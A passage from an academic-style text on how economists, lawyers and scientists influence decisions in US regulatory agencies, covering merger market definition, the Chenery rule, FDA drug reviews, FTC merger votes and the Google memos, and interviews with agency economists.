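Economists can also influence cases they never see, by designing the methods lawyers use. The best-known example is in merger cases, which depend heavily on how one defines the market. Two companies might sell 80 per cent of expensive ice cream but only 5 per cent of all desserts. In decisions of 1956 and 1962, the Supreme Court told lawyers to consider whether products were reasonably interchangeable and gave them a list of factors to weigh, but no method for combining them.

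The Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, adopted the hypothetical monopolist test in its 1982 Merger Guidelines. As later developed, the test has five steps.

1. Take a small group of products and a small area, usually beginning with what one of the merging firms sells.
2. Imagine that a single profit-seeking firm became the only present and future seller of those products there, while the terms for all other products stayed the same.
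3. Consider a small but significant and lasting rise in price, usually 5 per cent.
4. Estimate how many sales the firm would lose to other products or places, and whether it would still choose to raise the price that much.
5. If it would not, add the closest substitute and start again. The first group for which it would is the market.

In 1989 Barry Harris and Joseph Simons, who had both worked at the FTC, introduced a way to do the fourth step with fairly simple data, as Froeb, Kobayashi and Yun (2023), in *Organizational Form and Enforcement Innovation*, recount. Suppose that a tub of expensive ice cream sells for $10 and costs $6 to supply, so that the monopolist makes $4 on each one. A 5 per cent rise increases this to $4.50. If the monopolist loses a share L of its sales, it breaks even when

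4.50(1 − L) = 4.00

which gives L = 1/9, or about 11 per cent. More generally, the critical loss is

L = t / (t + m)

where t is the price rise and m is the profit margin, both as shares of the original price. Here that is 0.05 / 0.45. If 15 per cent of sales would go elsewhere, the rise would not pay, and expensive ice cream is not a market. The investigators then add the closest substitute, say ordinary ice cream. Buyers who switch from one to the other no longer count as lost. If the loss from the larger group is small enough, the two together are the market, and the merging firms' shares shrink accordingly.

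A small change in the wording of the test can change what counts as a market. In 1982 the question was whether the monopolist could increase its profits by raising the price 5 per cent. From 1984 it was whether a monopolist that maximised its profits would raise the price by that much. Suppose a 5 per cent rise in the price of expensive ice cream would lose the monopolist 10.5 per cent of its sales, and that losses grow in proportion to the rise. The monopolist would gain from a 5 per cent rise, but slightly more from a rise of about 3.8 per cent. Expensive ice cream would therefore be a market under the first wording but not under the second.

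The test shifted the lawyers' argument from whether buyers could switch products to the price at which they would. In *United States v. Archer-Daniels-Midland*, the government claimed that high fructose corn syrup was a market of its own. Soft drink makers could use sugar instead, so the two products seemed interchangeable, and the trial judge ruled against the government. But federal price supports kept sugar at least 10 per cent more expensive than corn syrup of the same sweetness. According to Werden (2002), in *The 1982 Merger Guidelines and the Ascent of the Hypothetical Monopolist Paradigm*, a syrup monopolist would have raised its price to just below that of sugar. The appeals court accepted this reasoning and left sugar out of the market.

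The method did not always help the agencies that had promoted it. In *United States v. Mercy Health Services*, a judge calculated that losing 8 per cent of patients would make a 5 per cent price rise unprofitable for a group of hospitals. He found that more than 8 per cent would probably go elsewhere, and concluded that the market was larger than the government claimed. Economists later objected to simple calculations of this kind. A high margin lowers the critical loss because each lost customer costs the firm more, but it also suggests that few customers leave when prices rise, since otherwise the firm would probably have charged less. In papers from 2003, economists who had worked at the two agencies tried to build this connection into the method.

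Werden, who helped create the test, has described how it entered the guidelines. Others had already published the basic idea, including the economist Morris Adelman in 1959. Werden used it in a 1978 Justice Department report on the coal industry, developing an insight from the department's chief economist. A lawyer, Tyler Baker, wrote the early drafts of the guidelines in 1981 and 1982. These mentioned the idea only as a theoretical point and gave practical advice that contradicted it. During the drafting, Werden wrote detailed notes for a talk in which he made the test the basis for defining markets. He sent them to William Baxter, the law professor who headed the antitrust division, and Baxter replied that he agreed with substantially all of them. The final guidelines matched the notes in substance.

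This is better evidence than most histories offer, because the drafts changed after an identifiable economist had argued for the change. It is still one participant's account, and Baxter may already have been inclined towards the idea. Helping to draft guidelines was part of Werden's job, but his larger influence came later, when the test spread to agencies and courts he had not been assigned to advise. The FTC refused to adopt it in 1982 and held a competing press conference on the day of its release, but joined the guidelines in 1992. Enforcement agencies in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand took up versions of it, and the European Commission adopted it as one way to define a market. American courts were free to ignore it but used it often, and Werden knew of no case that had explicitly rejected it.

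### Three routes and a dispute about choice

Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman, in *Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014), distinguished three ways economics affects government. The first is professional authority, the general respect that leads officials and journalists to value an economist's opinion. The second is institutional position, such as a seat on the committee that evaluates cases. The third, which they called cognitive infrastructure, consists of ways of reasoning that non-economists come to share and of devices for measuring and deciding. The hypothetical monopolist test is one such device.

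When leaders lose interest in economics, economists can lose a committee seat overnight, but a shared method may outlast them. Something like this happened at the FTC after 2021. Froeb and colleagues, who had all held senior posts in the agency's economics bureau, complained that a new chair's memo on priorities did not mention the bureau, and that the FTC had withdrawn guidelines on one class of mergers for reasons economists considered plainly wrong. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department drafted new general merger guidelines. Werden (2023), in *Gerrymandering Redux*, argued that the draft abandoned critical principles of market definition, and Jacobson, in *Market Mayhem*, thought that four decades of consistent method seemed to have ended. Economists had lost much of their position, yet the final guidelines still contain the formal test for defining a market, as The Sling, a website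 on competition policy, pointed out. The test now has less authority because it is one of several permitted methods.

Berman developed the third route in *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), arguing that an economic style of reasoning spread through the US government between the 1960s and the 1980s. Systems analysts, many from the RAND Corporation, brought cost-effectiveness analysis into the Defense Department and then into social policy. Economists who studied industries brought the economic style into antitrust and regulation. These analysts and economists trained students, staffed new policy schools and set up analysis offices inside agencies, so the style persisted after individual economists had left.

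The style treats efficiency, choice and competition as the natural goals of policy. In Berman's view, this made it harder to argue for other goals, such as equality, universal rights and limits on corporate power as such. A senator in the 1950s could oppose a merger because it would make a company too politically powerful. By the 1980s, a lawyer who made this argument in a merger case would have seemed to miss the point unless he could show an effect on prices or output. Berman thought the constraint affected Democrats more than Republicans. Democratic officials tended to accept the style as neutral expertise, whereas the Reagan administration used it only when it supported deregulation.

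The main reply is that elected officials and judges chose to give economists this influence. President Lyndon Johnson ordered agencies across the government to adopt the Defense Department's budgeting system in 1965. President Ronald Reagan appointed Miller and Baxter, who were known to favor economic analysis. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Supreme Court gave up a strict rule against certain restrictions on retailers and told judges to consider economic effects instead. Pautler cites the general move away from strict rules as a major reason the FTC's economists gained influence after 1970. On this view, economists provided analysis that people in authority already wanted. The FTC's change of direction after 2021 suggests that those people could also stop wanting it.

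Even if most of this is true, Berman could still be right about later officials. Johnson chose a budgeting system, but a junior official 20 years later inherited offices, precedents and colleagues that made one kind of argument easy and others awkward. A vote in favour also may not show full agreement. Thomas Rosch, an FTC commissioner, voted for a revision of the merger guidelines in 2010 while complaining that it looked too much like the work of economists with little regard for facts.

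The reply is strongest against the claim that economists displaced the people who were supposed to decide, because judges and presidents knew roughly what they were adopting and had lawyers to argue the other side. It is weaker against the claim that options narrowed, since a choice made openly in 1977 could still have kept officials from considering some options in 1997. To test that claim, a historian would need proposals that officials drafted and then dropped for not fitting the economic style. Archives hold some of these, but they have no record of proposals that officials never thought of.

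### Lawyers and the Chenery rule

Agency lawyers, by contrast, have influence because a court may strike down what the agency does. In the article with the seized drug example, Magill and Vermeule argued that doctrines about how judges should treat agencies also determine which professions prevail inside them. Their clearest example is the Chenery rule, which requires an agency to defend a decision on the reasons it gave when it made it.

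The rule comes from a dispute at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while it was reorganising, and the SEC refused to let them profit from the purchase. The SEC based its refusal on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the SEC on other grounds. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

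Suppose an agency bans a solvent because its toxicologists believe the fumes damage workers' lungs. A manufacturer sues, and the lung study turns out to be badly flawed. While preparing for court, the agency's lawyer notices that the solvent also catches fire easily. Without the Chenery rule, she could defend the ban as a fire precaution and might win. She would then have chosen the agency's official reason for the ban, although her job was only to defend it. Under the rule, the judge would set the ban aside or send it back, and the agency would have to decide again with its toxicologists and fire experts involved.

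The rule therefore gives scientists, economists and political appointees a say that lawyers cannot replace afterwards. Magill and Vermeule saw this as its main effect, and thought it explained the rule better than the usual constitutional arguments do. But they also noticed an opposite effect, because an agency that cannot repair its reasons later has good cause to show lawyers its drafts early. The lawyer might tell the toxicologists to add a section on fire before the agency announces anything, or to leave out a finding that would be hard to defend. This is within her remit if she was asked whether the draft would survive in court. But if her comments lead the agency to ban a different solvent, one with more evidence on file, she has started to set its priorities. The rule could therefore increase lawyers' influence on the agency's choices while reducing their freedom in court. Which effect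 is larger depends on how the agency works.

Other doctrines shift influence too. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. Before then, an agency lawyer who thought a statute had one correct meaning could block a policy by declaring it illegal. After *Chevron*, the lawyer described a range of acceptable readings, and scientists or political appointees chose among them. Magill and Vermeule took this point from Donald Elliott's writing on the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. If Elliott was right, agency lawyers should now be regaining some of the influence they lost, and researchers can test this by comparing the same agencies before and after the 2024 ruling.

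Presidents have made a similar change through review procedures. Since Reagan, executive orders have required agencies to prepare regulatory impact analyses, which assess a proposed rule's benefits, costs and alternatives, and to submit them to a White House office. An agency that must limit pollution as far as is feasible needs lawyers to interpret "feasible", while one that must find the rule with the largest net benefit relies mostly on economists. Presidents gave economists this influence deliberately, so much of it is within their remit, but economists' choices about which benefits to count may go beyond it.

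The argument is less convincing for "hard look" review, in which judges check whether an agency reasoned properly from the facts to its decision. Some scholars believe that agencies respond by presenting policy choices as pure science, which gives scientists more control. Others believe that agencies give lawyers more control because they can predict what judges, as fellow lawyers, will accept. Magill and Vermeule said that both could be true, in different agencies or even in the same one at different times. That is reasonable, but almost any shift of influence between scientists and lawyers would then fit the argument. In a review of the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, Michael Herz called the argument important and novel but its observations preliminary. The Chenery rule is a good reason to look for a shift in influence, but its existence does not show that one occurred.

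### Two drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration

In September 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired doctor and pharmacologist, the William S. Merrell Company's application to sell thalidomide. The sedative was already popular in West Germany and Britain. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and allowed them to start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

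Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the evidence poor. In November she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, so the company had to submit more data, which started a new 60-day period, and this happened several times. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she asked Merrell what it knew. By May she was asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell's representatives repeatedly called and visited her, and they complained to her superiors, who supported her. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects. The United States had far fewer cases, mostly because the drug never went on general sale there, though Merrell had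 given it to more than a thousand doctors for supposed trials.

Kelsey had enormous influence on the decision, and she stayed within her remit. The FDA had assigned her to judge whether the drug was safe, and each of her requests was about safety. By sending applications back, she affected the timing of the decision as well as its content. The transport analyst came to control the board's choices in the same way. But the law allowed the FDA to reject incomplete applications, and Kelsey used that power as intended, so the case was less unusual than the deadline makes it look.

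The documents are especially valuable because they show Frances Kelsey's reasons at the time she reviewed thalidomide. She saw weak data, then a sign of nerve damage, and wondered what the drug might do to a foetus, but she didn't predict the birth defects. A historian who knew only the outcome might credit her with more foresight than she had, or put the delay down to luck or slow paperwork. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter linked her review to habits that FDA medical officers had developed during the 1950s, so another reviewer might have raised some of the same objections.

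The episode also affected legislation. In October 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. Writing laws was outside Kelsey's remit, but this was hardly lateral influence, because newspapers had made her famous that summer and Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry for years, already had a bill.

Specialists had a similar assignment when the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in June 2021, but the result was the opposite. Biogen had tested the drug in two large trials with the same design and stopped both in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, while the other trial found no benefit. FDA staff then worked unusually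 closely with Biogen to interpret the results.

The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, concluded that the trials did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. He objected to relying on the successful trial and explaining away the failed one. The agency's clinical reviewers were much more favourable. In November 2020 a committee of outside advisers considered whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway, and three committee members resigned.

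FDA leaders used a procedure called accelerated approval instead of simply declaring the statisticians wrong. It allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many researchers consider a cause of the disease. The main question became whether removing plaques would probably slow patients' decline, rather than whether the drug had already done so. The failed trial was still relevant to this new question, but it counted for less.

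The statistical reviewers were working within their remit when they objected, and senior officials had the formal authority to overrule them, so the approval is not an example of specialists influencing decisions beyond their remit. It doesn't quite fit as an example of an organisation neglecting competent advice either, because FDA officials discussed the objections at length and wrote memos explaining why they disagreed. A congressional investigation in 2022 criticised the agency mainly for its irregular dealings with Biogen and for switching abruptly to accelerated approval after months of considering ordinary approval. The switch is more troubling as a matter of staff influence, because the outside committee never had a chance to advise on accelerated approval. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, partly because Medicare had severely restricted payment for it. Neither the approval nor Biogen's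 decision settles whether the statisticians were right.

Both reviews are famous for reasons that make them poor guides to a drug agency's ordinary work. If thalidomide had been harmless, few people would know that Kelsey had delayed it, and Merrell's complaints about her might look reasonable. Other reviewers have presumably asked equally careful questions about drugs that turned out to be safe and useful, and patients waited longer as a result. Aducanumab attracted attention because the dispute was bitter and the FDA published the dissenting reviews. Researchers who want to know how often reviewers delay a drug, or how often their superiors overrule them, would have to start with every application from a given period, including the hundreds that are little known.

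## Staff recommendations, votes and interviews in regulatory agencies

The FTC's merger files are closer to a full set of cases than two famous drug reviews are. In a serious merger investigation, the agency's lawyers and economists write separate memos, and the commissioners then decide whether to challenge the deal. A researcher with access to the files can compare both professions' advice with the outcome in dozens of cases, including many that nobody outside the industry remembers.

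### Votes on mergers

Coate, Higgins and McChesney (1990), in *Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges*, studied about 70 mergers between competitors that the FTC investigated from 1982 to 1986. They used confidential memos, and Malcolm Coate's job as an FTC economist helps explain their access. They recorded how the lawyers and the economists each assessed the factors that matter under the merger guidelines, such as how hard it would be for new firms to enter the market. They also measured political pressure by the congressional hearings that commissioners had to attend and the press coverage of mergers.

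They then estimated how each of these was related to the chance of a challenge. In simplified form, the model is

P(challenge) = Φ(a + bL + cE + dP)

where L is the lawyers' assessment, E is the economists' assessment, P is political pressure, and Φ turns any number into a probability between zero and one. If b is large, a more hostile assessment from the lawyers goes with many more challenges among mergers that the economists assessed in the same way and that faced the same pressure. Coate and his co-authors found that all three mattered, and that the lawyers' assessments carried more weight than the economists'. More political pressure went with more challenges, even among mergers that the staff had assessed alike.

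A model like this learns most from the cases in which lawyers and economists disagree. Suppose an agency reviews 100 mergers, with these invented results:

| Who favours a challenge | Mergers | Challenged | Share challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and economists | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Lawyers only | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Economists only | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Neither | 40 | 2 | 5% |

With the other group's view held constant, the lawyers' support raises the share of challenges by 50 to 55 percentage points, and the economists' support raises it by only 30 to 35. The difference is less visible in the simple match rates, where the commissioners side with the lawyers in 83 cases and with the economists in 77, because the two professions agree on 70 of the mergers. Such estimates can be fragile. In the table, economists alone favoured a challenge in only five cases, so one different vote would move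 that row by 20 points, and the actual study had fewer mergers than this example.

The model can hold constant only what the researchers recorded. Suppose an executive wrote an email, which they did not record, boasting that the merger would let him raise prices. If the email convinced the lawyers and the commissioners separately, the estimate of the lawyers' influence would include the email's effect. The lawyers could also have learned which cases the commissioners liked and recommended those, as Dahl's chameleon senator would have done. The sample leaves out mergers that the staff let through after a quick look and deals that companies never proposed because their own lawyers expected trouble. If FTC staff had their largest effect on those deals, a study of votes would miss it.

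Most of the influence the study measured was also within the staff's remit, since the FTC asks both groups for a recommendation. One part of the result is closer to lateral influence. The commissioners apparently gave the lawyers' answers more weight than the economists' on how easily a new firm could enter a market, which is largely an economic question. But even this example is borderline, because a lawyer has to form a view on entry to know whether a case would survive in court.

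The finding about politics caused an open dispute. Baer and Balto (1999), who had both held senior posts in the FTC's competition bureau, answered a later article by McChesney by arguing that politics does not improperly influence enforcement. They had reason to defend the bureau, but political influence is not necessarily improper. Commissioners who become stricter because Congress wants stricter enforcement may simply be doing what elected officials have asked. Coate (2002), in *A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied FTC merger decisions between 1983 and 2000 and found support for a model in which the President sets the agenda within limits acceptable to Congress. Some of what the 1990 study counted as pressure may therefore have been ordinary political direction.

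Politics and institutional interests could also matter after a full trial. The FTC tries some merger cases before its own administrative judges, and the commissioners then hear the appeal. Coate and Kleit found that the commissioners' rulings on appeal were affected by institutional factors as well as by the merits of the case under earlier court decisions.

### Two professions reading the same claims

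Companies often defend a merger by claiming efficiencies, such as the savings from closing a duplicate warehouse. Lawyers and economists at the FTC assess these claims in separate memos, so researchers can directly compare how the two professions judge the same claims. Coate and Andrew Heimert did so for 186 investigations from 1997 to 2007 in *Merger Efficiencies at the Federal Trade Commission* (2009).

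The economists accepted roughly 27 per cent of the claims they considered and rejected about 12 per cent, while the lawyers accepted roughly 8 per cent and rejected about 32 per cent. Both groups left about three in five claims undecided. Of the claims they reached a view on, the economists accepted about seven in ten and the lawyers about two in ten.

The difference between the two jobs probably explains part of a gap this large. A lawyer who may have to argue against the merger in court has little to gain from conceding that it would save money, while an economist with the FTC's "two hats" also has to tell the commissioners whether the case is worth bringing. Training may also contribute, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the job using these counts.

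The gap also shows that the choice of adviser could matter, because commissioners who heard only from lawyers would get a much less favorable view of claimed savings. It does not show that the economists' memos changed any votes. A commissioner could accept the economists' figure for the savings and still challenge the merger because the likely price rise was larger. And since both groups left most claims undecided, efficiencies were probably not the deciding issue in many of these cases. Coate (2009), in *Bush, Clinton, Bush*, examined efficiencies alongside theories of harm and market structure in a broader study of twenty years of FTC merger investigations.

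### The 2012 Google memos

The FTC's investigation of Google is a rare case in which the public can read the advice of both the lawyers and the economists. The lawyers' memo was 169 pages long and dated August 8, 2012, according to Edelman's *Beyond the FTC Memorandum*. The FTC accidentally released part of it in 2015 when responding to a request from the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2021, Politico published a fuller set of documents that included the economists' memo.

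In January 2013 the FTC's commissioners voted unanimously to end the 19-month investigation of Google after the company agreed to change some practices (eWeek, *Document Shows FTC Staff Wanted to Sue Google on Antitrust Issues*). Many people concluded in 2015 that the commissioners had overruled their staff. Fortune (2015), for example, wrote that high-level staff had seen grounds for antitrust charges but the FTC had decided otherwise. After Politico's release, Marketplace said in *The FTC had a monopoly lawsuit against Google in its sights* (2021) that commissioners had ignored evidence of a growing monopoly.

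Three commissioners who had voted on the case gave a different account. In a joint statement with Maureen Ohlhausen, Ramirez and Brill (2015) wrote that the decision on search, the main subject of the investigation, matched the recommendations of the competition bureau, the economics bureau and the general counsel's office. They added that some staff lawyers had raised concerns about other practices, and that the FTC had obtained commitments from Google in response. Google's *The 2012 FTC staff papers* made a similar point about the design of its search engine, though Google had an obvious interest in making it.

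These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the investigation covered four practices and the lawyers recommended suing over three of them. The economists, according to the technology writer Dan Luu, "made the case that the investigation should be dropped".

| Practice | Lawyers | Economists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Google's own services in search results | Do not sue | Drop it | No action |
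| Copying content from rival websites | Sue | Drop it | Google promised to let sites opt out |
| Making it hard to manage adverts on Google and rival platforms together | Sue | Drop it | Google promised to lift the limits |
| Contracts that restricted websites' use of rival search and advertising services | Sue | Drop it | No action |

If a researcher counts only lawsuits, the commissioners followed the lawyers on one of the four practices and the economists on all four. If the researcher treats Google's promises as a partial success for the lawyers, the lawyers got at least some of what they wanted on three of them. If the whole investigation counts as one decision, the commissioners sided with the economists over the lawyers. A regression on votes needs a rule for such cases, and the choice of rule could change which profession seems more powerful.

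The record contains almost no evidence of who persuaded whom on search results, because the lawyers and economists gave the same advice. The commissioners' decision would have matched both memos even if they had read only one, or neither. The other three practices are more informative because the advice differed, but the commissioners also had their own reasons to avoid a lawsuit. Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision* points out that the staff were pessimistic about winning in court, and that European officials had signalled that they would settle their parallel investigation. A cautious commissioner could therefore have reached the economists' conclusion without accepting their economic analysis.

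The lawyers may also have had more effect than one would infer from the votes. Google had a reason to offer changes because it faced a possible lawsuit, and a long memo recommending a suit made that threat more credible. Comparing the lawyers' recommendation with the absence of a lawsuit would miss this effect. Testing for it would require knowing when Google made its offers, what it knew about the staff's views, and what the commissioners thought before they received the memos.

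Whether either memo was right is disputed. Luu considers the lawyers' case moderately strong and finds major errors in core parts of the economists' memo. Manne and Auer (2021), in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*, contest the claim that the agency missed its chance. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly, in a case the Justice Department brought in 2020. That case centred on payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, so it doesn't settle whether the three lawsuits the FTC's lawyers proposed in 2012 would have succeeded. Nor would knowing whether the economists' memo was right show whether it influenced the vote, since the commissioners may have relied on it even if it was badly wrong, or ignored it and voted the same way even if it was right.

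### What agency economists say about their own influence

Vote records don't show what happens before staff finish their advice, so researchers have mostly asked the staff. Williams (2008), in *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*, reported interviews with senior economists from seven departments and agencies, including the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He apparently interviewed 12 economists, judging by a later count in a document from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure. Each interview lasted between 40 minutes and nearly two hours.

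Williams asked the economists to rate how much economic analysis usually influenced their agency's rules, from 1 (almost none) to 10 (a great deal). Their answers ranged from 2 to 10 and averaged about 5. He then asked how much influence it should have. The eleven who gave a number averaged 8, although Williams reported the average as about 7.5, and none chose less than 5. The only economist who saw no gap between the usual and the ideal influence had rated the usual influence at 10.

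These scores are opinions, not counts of rules. Two economists who had each changed half of their agency's rules might score their influence as 4 and 7, depending on what they had hoped for. Williams didn't ask them to list the rules that their analysis had changed. He did reproduce figures on how officials had used 20 economic analyses, taken from a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the officials, ten analyses had helped identify the most cost-effective approach, and seven had affected details such as a rule's coverage or starting date. Two had served to defend or document a decision, and one had played no role.

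On those figures, 17 of 20 analyses shaped a rule in some way, which sounds much better than a score of 5. A President had ordered agencies to prepare the analyses, so officials had good reason to present them as useful, while economists had reason to feel undervalued. Both sets of answers could also be accurate, because an analysis can change when a rule takes effect without changing the decision to adopt it.

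Outsiders have found it just as hard to measure the effect. Hahn and Tetlock, two economists whom Williams discusses, reviewed the evidence and found little sign of a large overall impact, though they could not rule one out. Williams replied that outsiders can't see the changes officials make to drafts before an agency publishes anything. He is right that published rules would not show this kind of influence, but for the same reason, outsiders can't check an economist's claim to have had it.

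### When the analysis arrives

Many of the economists Williams interviewed said their agencies chose an option first and asked for the analysis afterwards. One called the regulatory impact analysis "nice neat packaging" for a decision others had already made. Another complained that his agency ruled out serious discussion of alternatives early on. Several blamed deadlines, including false ones, for which economists rushed to finish an analysis that then sat on someone's desk for months.

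Stuart Shapiro, a political scientist who had once reviewed rules for the White House, looked at whether an economist's position in the agency made a difference. *Economists in the Bureaucracy* (Shapiro and Stanley, 2016) drew on interviews with 15 agency economists. Those who worked in the office that wrote a rule (the program office) were more likely to be present when officials first discussed the options, but its managers also wrote their performance appraisals. One economist said that managers did not need to ask for a particular result, because "people aren't stupid". Economists in a separate office could object more freely, but they often heard about a rule only after the agency had committed itself, and one described trying to get involved at the beginning as "an ongoing campaign".

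Shapiro (2017), in *Structure and Process*, reported a similar trade-off from interviews with 16 people who worked on cost-benefit analysis and 16 who worked on environmental impact assessment. Together they had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. Analysts with more independence could challenge the agency's preferred choice more easily, but they joined later and may have had less effect on the agency's habits over time. Most still preferred independence. The 2016 interviews came from a broader project by Shapiro, so the two publications may describe some of the same people and shouldn't count as fully separate evidence.

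The agreement between economists and environmental analysts is more useful, because the two groups often want different rules. A complaint from economists alone might have reflected a dislike of regulation, but environmental analysts usually have no such reason to complain about arriving late. Shapiro's results therefore make it more likely that the timing problem comes from how agencies organise advice, and less likely that it comes from the politics of one profession.

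### Pressure to change the numbers

Most of the economists in Williams's study said managers had pressed them to make an analysis fit a decision, and all of them described the pressure as subtle. One had never seen anyone rewarded for an analysis that suggested less regulation. Another said you "do everything you can to bump up benefits". Their only regular protection came from reviewers at the White House budget office, who could send a rule back if its analysis was poor. New political appointees often ignored warnings that a rule could be sent back until it happened to one of their own.

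Williams himself faced more overt pressure at the FDA. In the 1990s the agency prepared a rule requiring seafood companies to identify and control safety hazards. The official drafting the rule told him it would probably do little for public health and was mainly meant to stop Congress from moving seafood safety to the Department of Agriculture. Williams, the chief economist on the rule, estimated that its costs would be about ten times its benefits. His superiors told him not to come back to work unless he agreed to change the figures.

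He gave in and the program office supplied much lower cost estimates, though he managed to keep his own as an upper bound. Senior managers asked two scientists to estimate the benefits, and the scientists assumed that the rule would prevent half of all illnesses from seafood. When reviewers at the budget office objected, the White House told them to drop their objections. Williams says that the predicted fall in illness never happened.

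This is one man's account, and the managers might describe the same events as a disagreement about uncertain estimates. It is somewhat more credible because Williams admits to going along with figures he did not believe, but he also had reasons to tell it. After 27 years at the FDA, he joined the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that promotes market-oriented ideas and published both his study and Shapiro and Stanley's essay. *The Role of Economists in the Federal Regulatory Process* (Williams, 2008), a policy brief based on the interviews, recommended separate offices for economists and more laws that require agencies to weigh costs and benefits, both of which would give his profession more influence.

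The interviews still have some value. Several economists admitted that their colleagues presented results badly or gave in too easily when challenged, and none thought that a decision-maker should have to choose the option with the largest net benefit. But a study in which one agency economist asks others whether agencies listen to economists enough is better for identifying complaints than for measuring how common the problems are. Matching interviews with the managers would help. For ACUS's *Agency Economists* (2019), Jerry Ellig interviewed 15 senior officials who were economists and ten who were not.

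### Whether the older findings still apply

The FTC votes come from the 1980s, the efficiency claims from 1997 to 2007, and the interviews from 2008 to about 2016. Some of what these sources describe depends on practices that change slowly, such as managers writing the appraisals of the economists who work for them. A 2025 study of the Federal Communications Commission by Ellig and colleagues still treated economists' place on the organisation chart as important.

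In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies, including the FTC, to send their significant rules to the White House for review. The economists in Williams's study depended heavily on such reviewers, so economists at these agencies may have gained support. The same order required executive branch employees to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. Agency lawyers are therefore less able to stop a policy by calling it illegal, which works against the influence they might expect to gain from the end of *Chevron*.

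The direction of pressure may have changed as well. In January 2025 Trump told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for every new one they proposed. A manager who wants to repeal a rule has reason to ask for high estimates of its costs and low estimates of its benefits, the reverse of what Williams faced. If the interviews reflected a general habit of fitting analysis to decisions, economists should now report this opposite pressure. Complaints should instead have become rarer if the pressure came only from a preference for regulation in health agencies.

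The American evidence is an even weaker guide to Europe. Since 2003, the European Commission has had a chief competition economist, whose team is separate from the officials who handle cases. But the Commission adopts merger decisions as a body and does not publish how each member voted, so researchers could not simply repeat the FTC studies there.

### Comparing the votes with the interviews

The merger study and Williams's interviews are fairly consistent about lawyers' influence. In the merger study, lawyers' assessments carried more weight than economists'. In the interviews, economists complained that agencies relied on precedent and that lawyers preferred whatever had survived in court before. One economist admitted to neglecting uncertainty in his estimates because lawyers would use it to win the argument. The interviews may help explain the merger study's statistical result, although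 they come from different agencies and mostly from a later period.

The evidence seems to conflict on how much economists matter. In the Google case, the economists advised against any lawsuit and the commissioners brought none, and economists have had an established role in FTC merger cases for decades. In the health and safety agencies, many economists felt they were brought in only to justify a decision. The type of agency probably explains part of the difference. According to Williams's policy brief, the FTC had one economist for every 16 employees in 2007 and 2008, while the EPA had one for every 91 and the FDA one for every 500. The legal questions also differ, since a merger case depends on competition, which economists study, while a food safety rule depends first on whether people will get ill.

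Williams also found that economists whose agencies had to consider costs under a statute reported little difference between the influence they had and the influence they wanted. Where only an executive order required cost analysis, managers found it easier to treat it as paperwork. This suggests that influence depends partly on what a court or an outside reviewer could do to the decision, but the evidence is weak because there were so few economists in each group.

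Vote counts are most misleading when someone changes the advice before it is recorded. The FDA issued the seafood rule in 1995 with an analysis that supported it. A researcher comparing published analyses with final rules would conclude that the agency had followed its economists, but according to Williams, the managers had chosen the rule first and then dictated the numbers.

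## Field studies of lawyers, safety managers and risk managers in companies

Companies rarely publish internal votes or staff memos, so researchers who study specialists there mostly interview them or watch them work. Watching can reveal what a comparison of published documents would miss. For example, an observer in the right office at the FDA could have seen managers dictate the figures for the seafood rule. But one person can watch only a few offices, and the companies choose whom to let in.

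### The threat of wrongful-discharge suits

One well-known study of specialists in companies was done without visiting any companies. American employers have traditionally hired workers "at will", so either side can end the job at any time and for almost any reason. State courts later made three broad exceptions. According to *The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, ten states came to recognise all three, while a few, including Georgia and Rhode Island, never changed the rule. One exception, the implied contract, lets a fired employee sue if the employer had in effect promised not to fire people without good cause. In *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (1980), for example, Michigan's highest court let an employee rely on a company policy of firing people only for just cause.

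The sociologist Lauren Edelman and two colleagues studied how specialists described this risk to employers. In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) surveyed published cases in six states to estimate the danger that the implied contract theory posed, then analysed articles about it in personnel and law journals. The articles described a far greater threat than the cases supported. Typical titles from the 1980s were "How to Prevent Wrongful Termination Lawsuits" and "Procedures That Safeguard Your Right to Fire", and two writers announced that employers had "finally" won a few cases.

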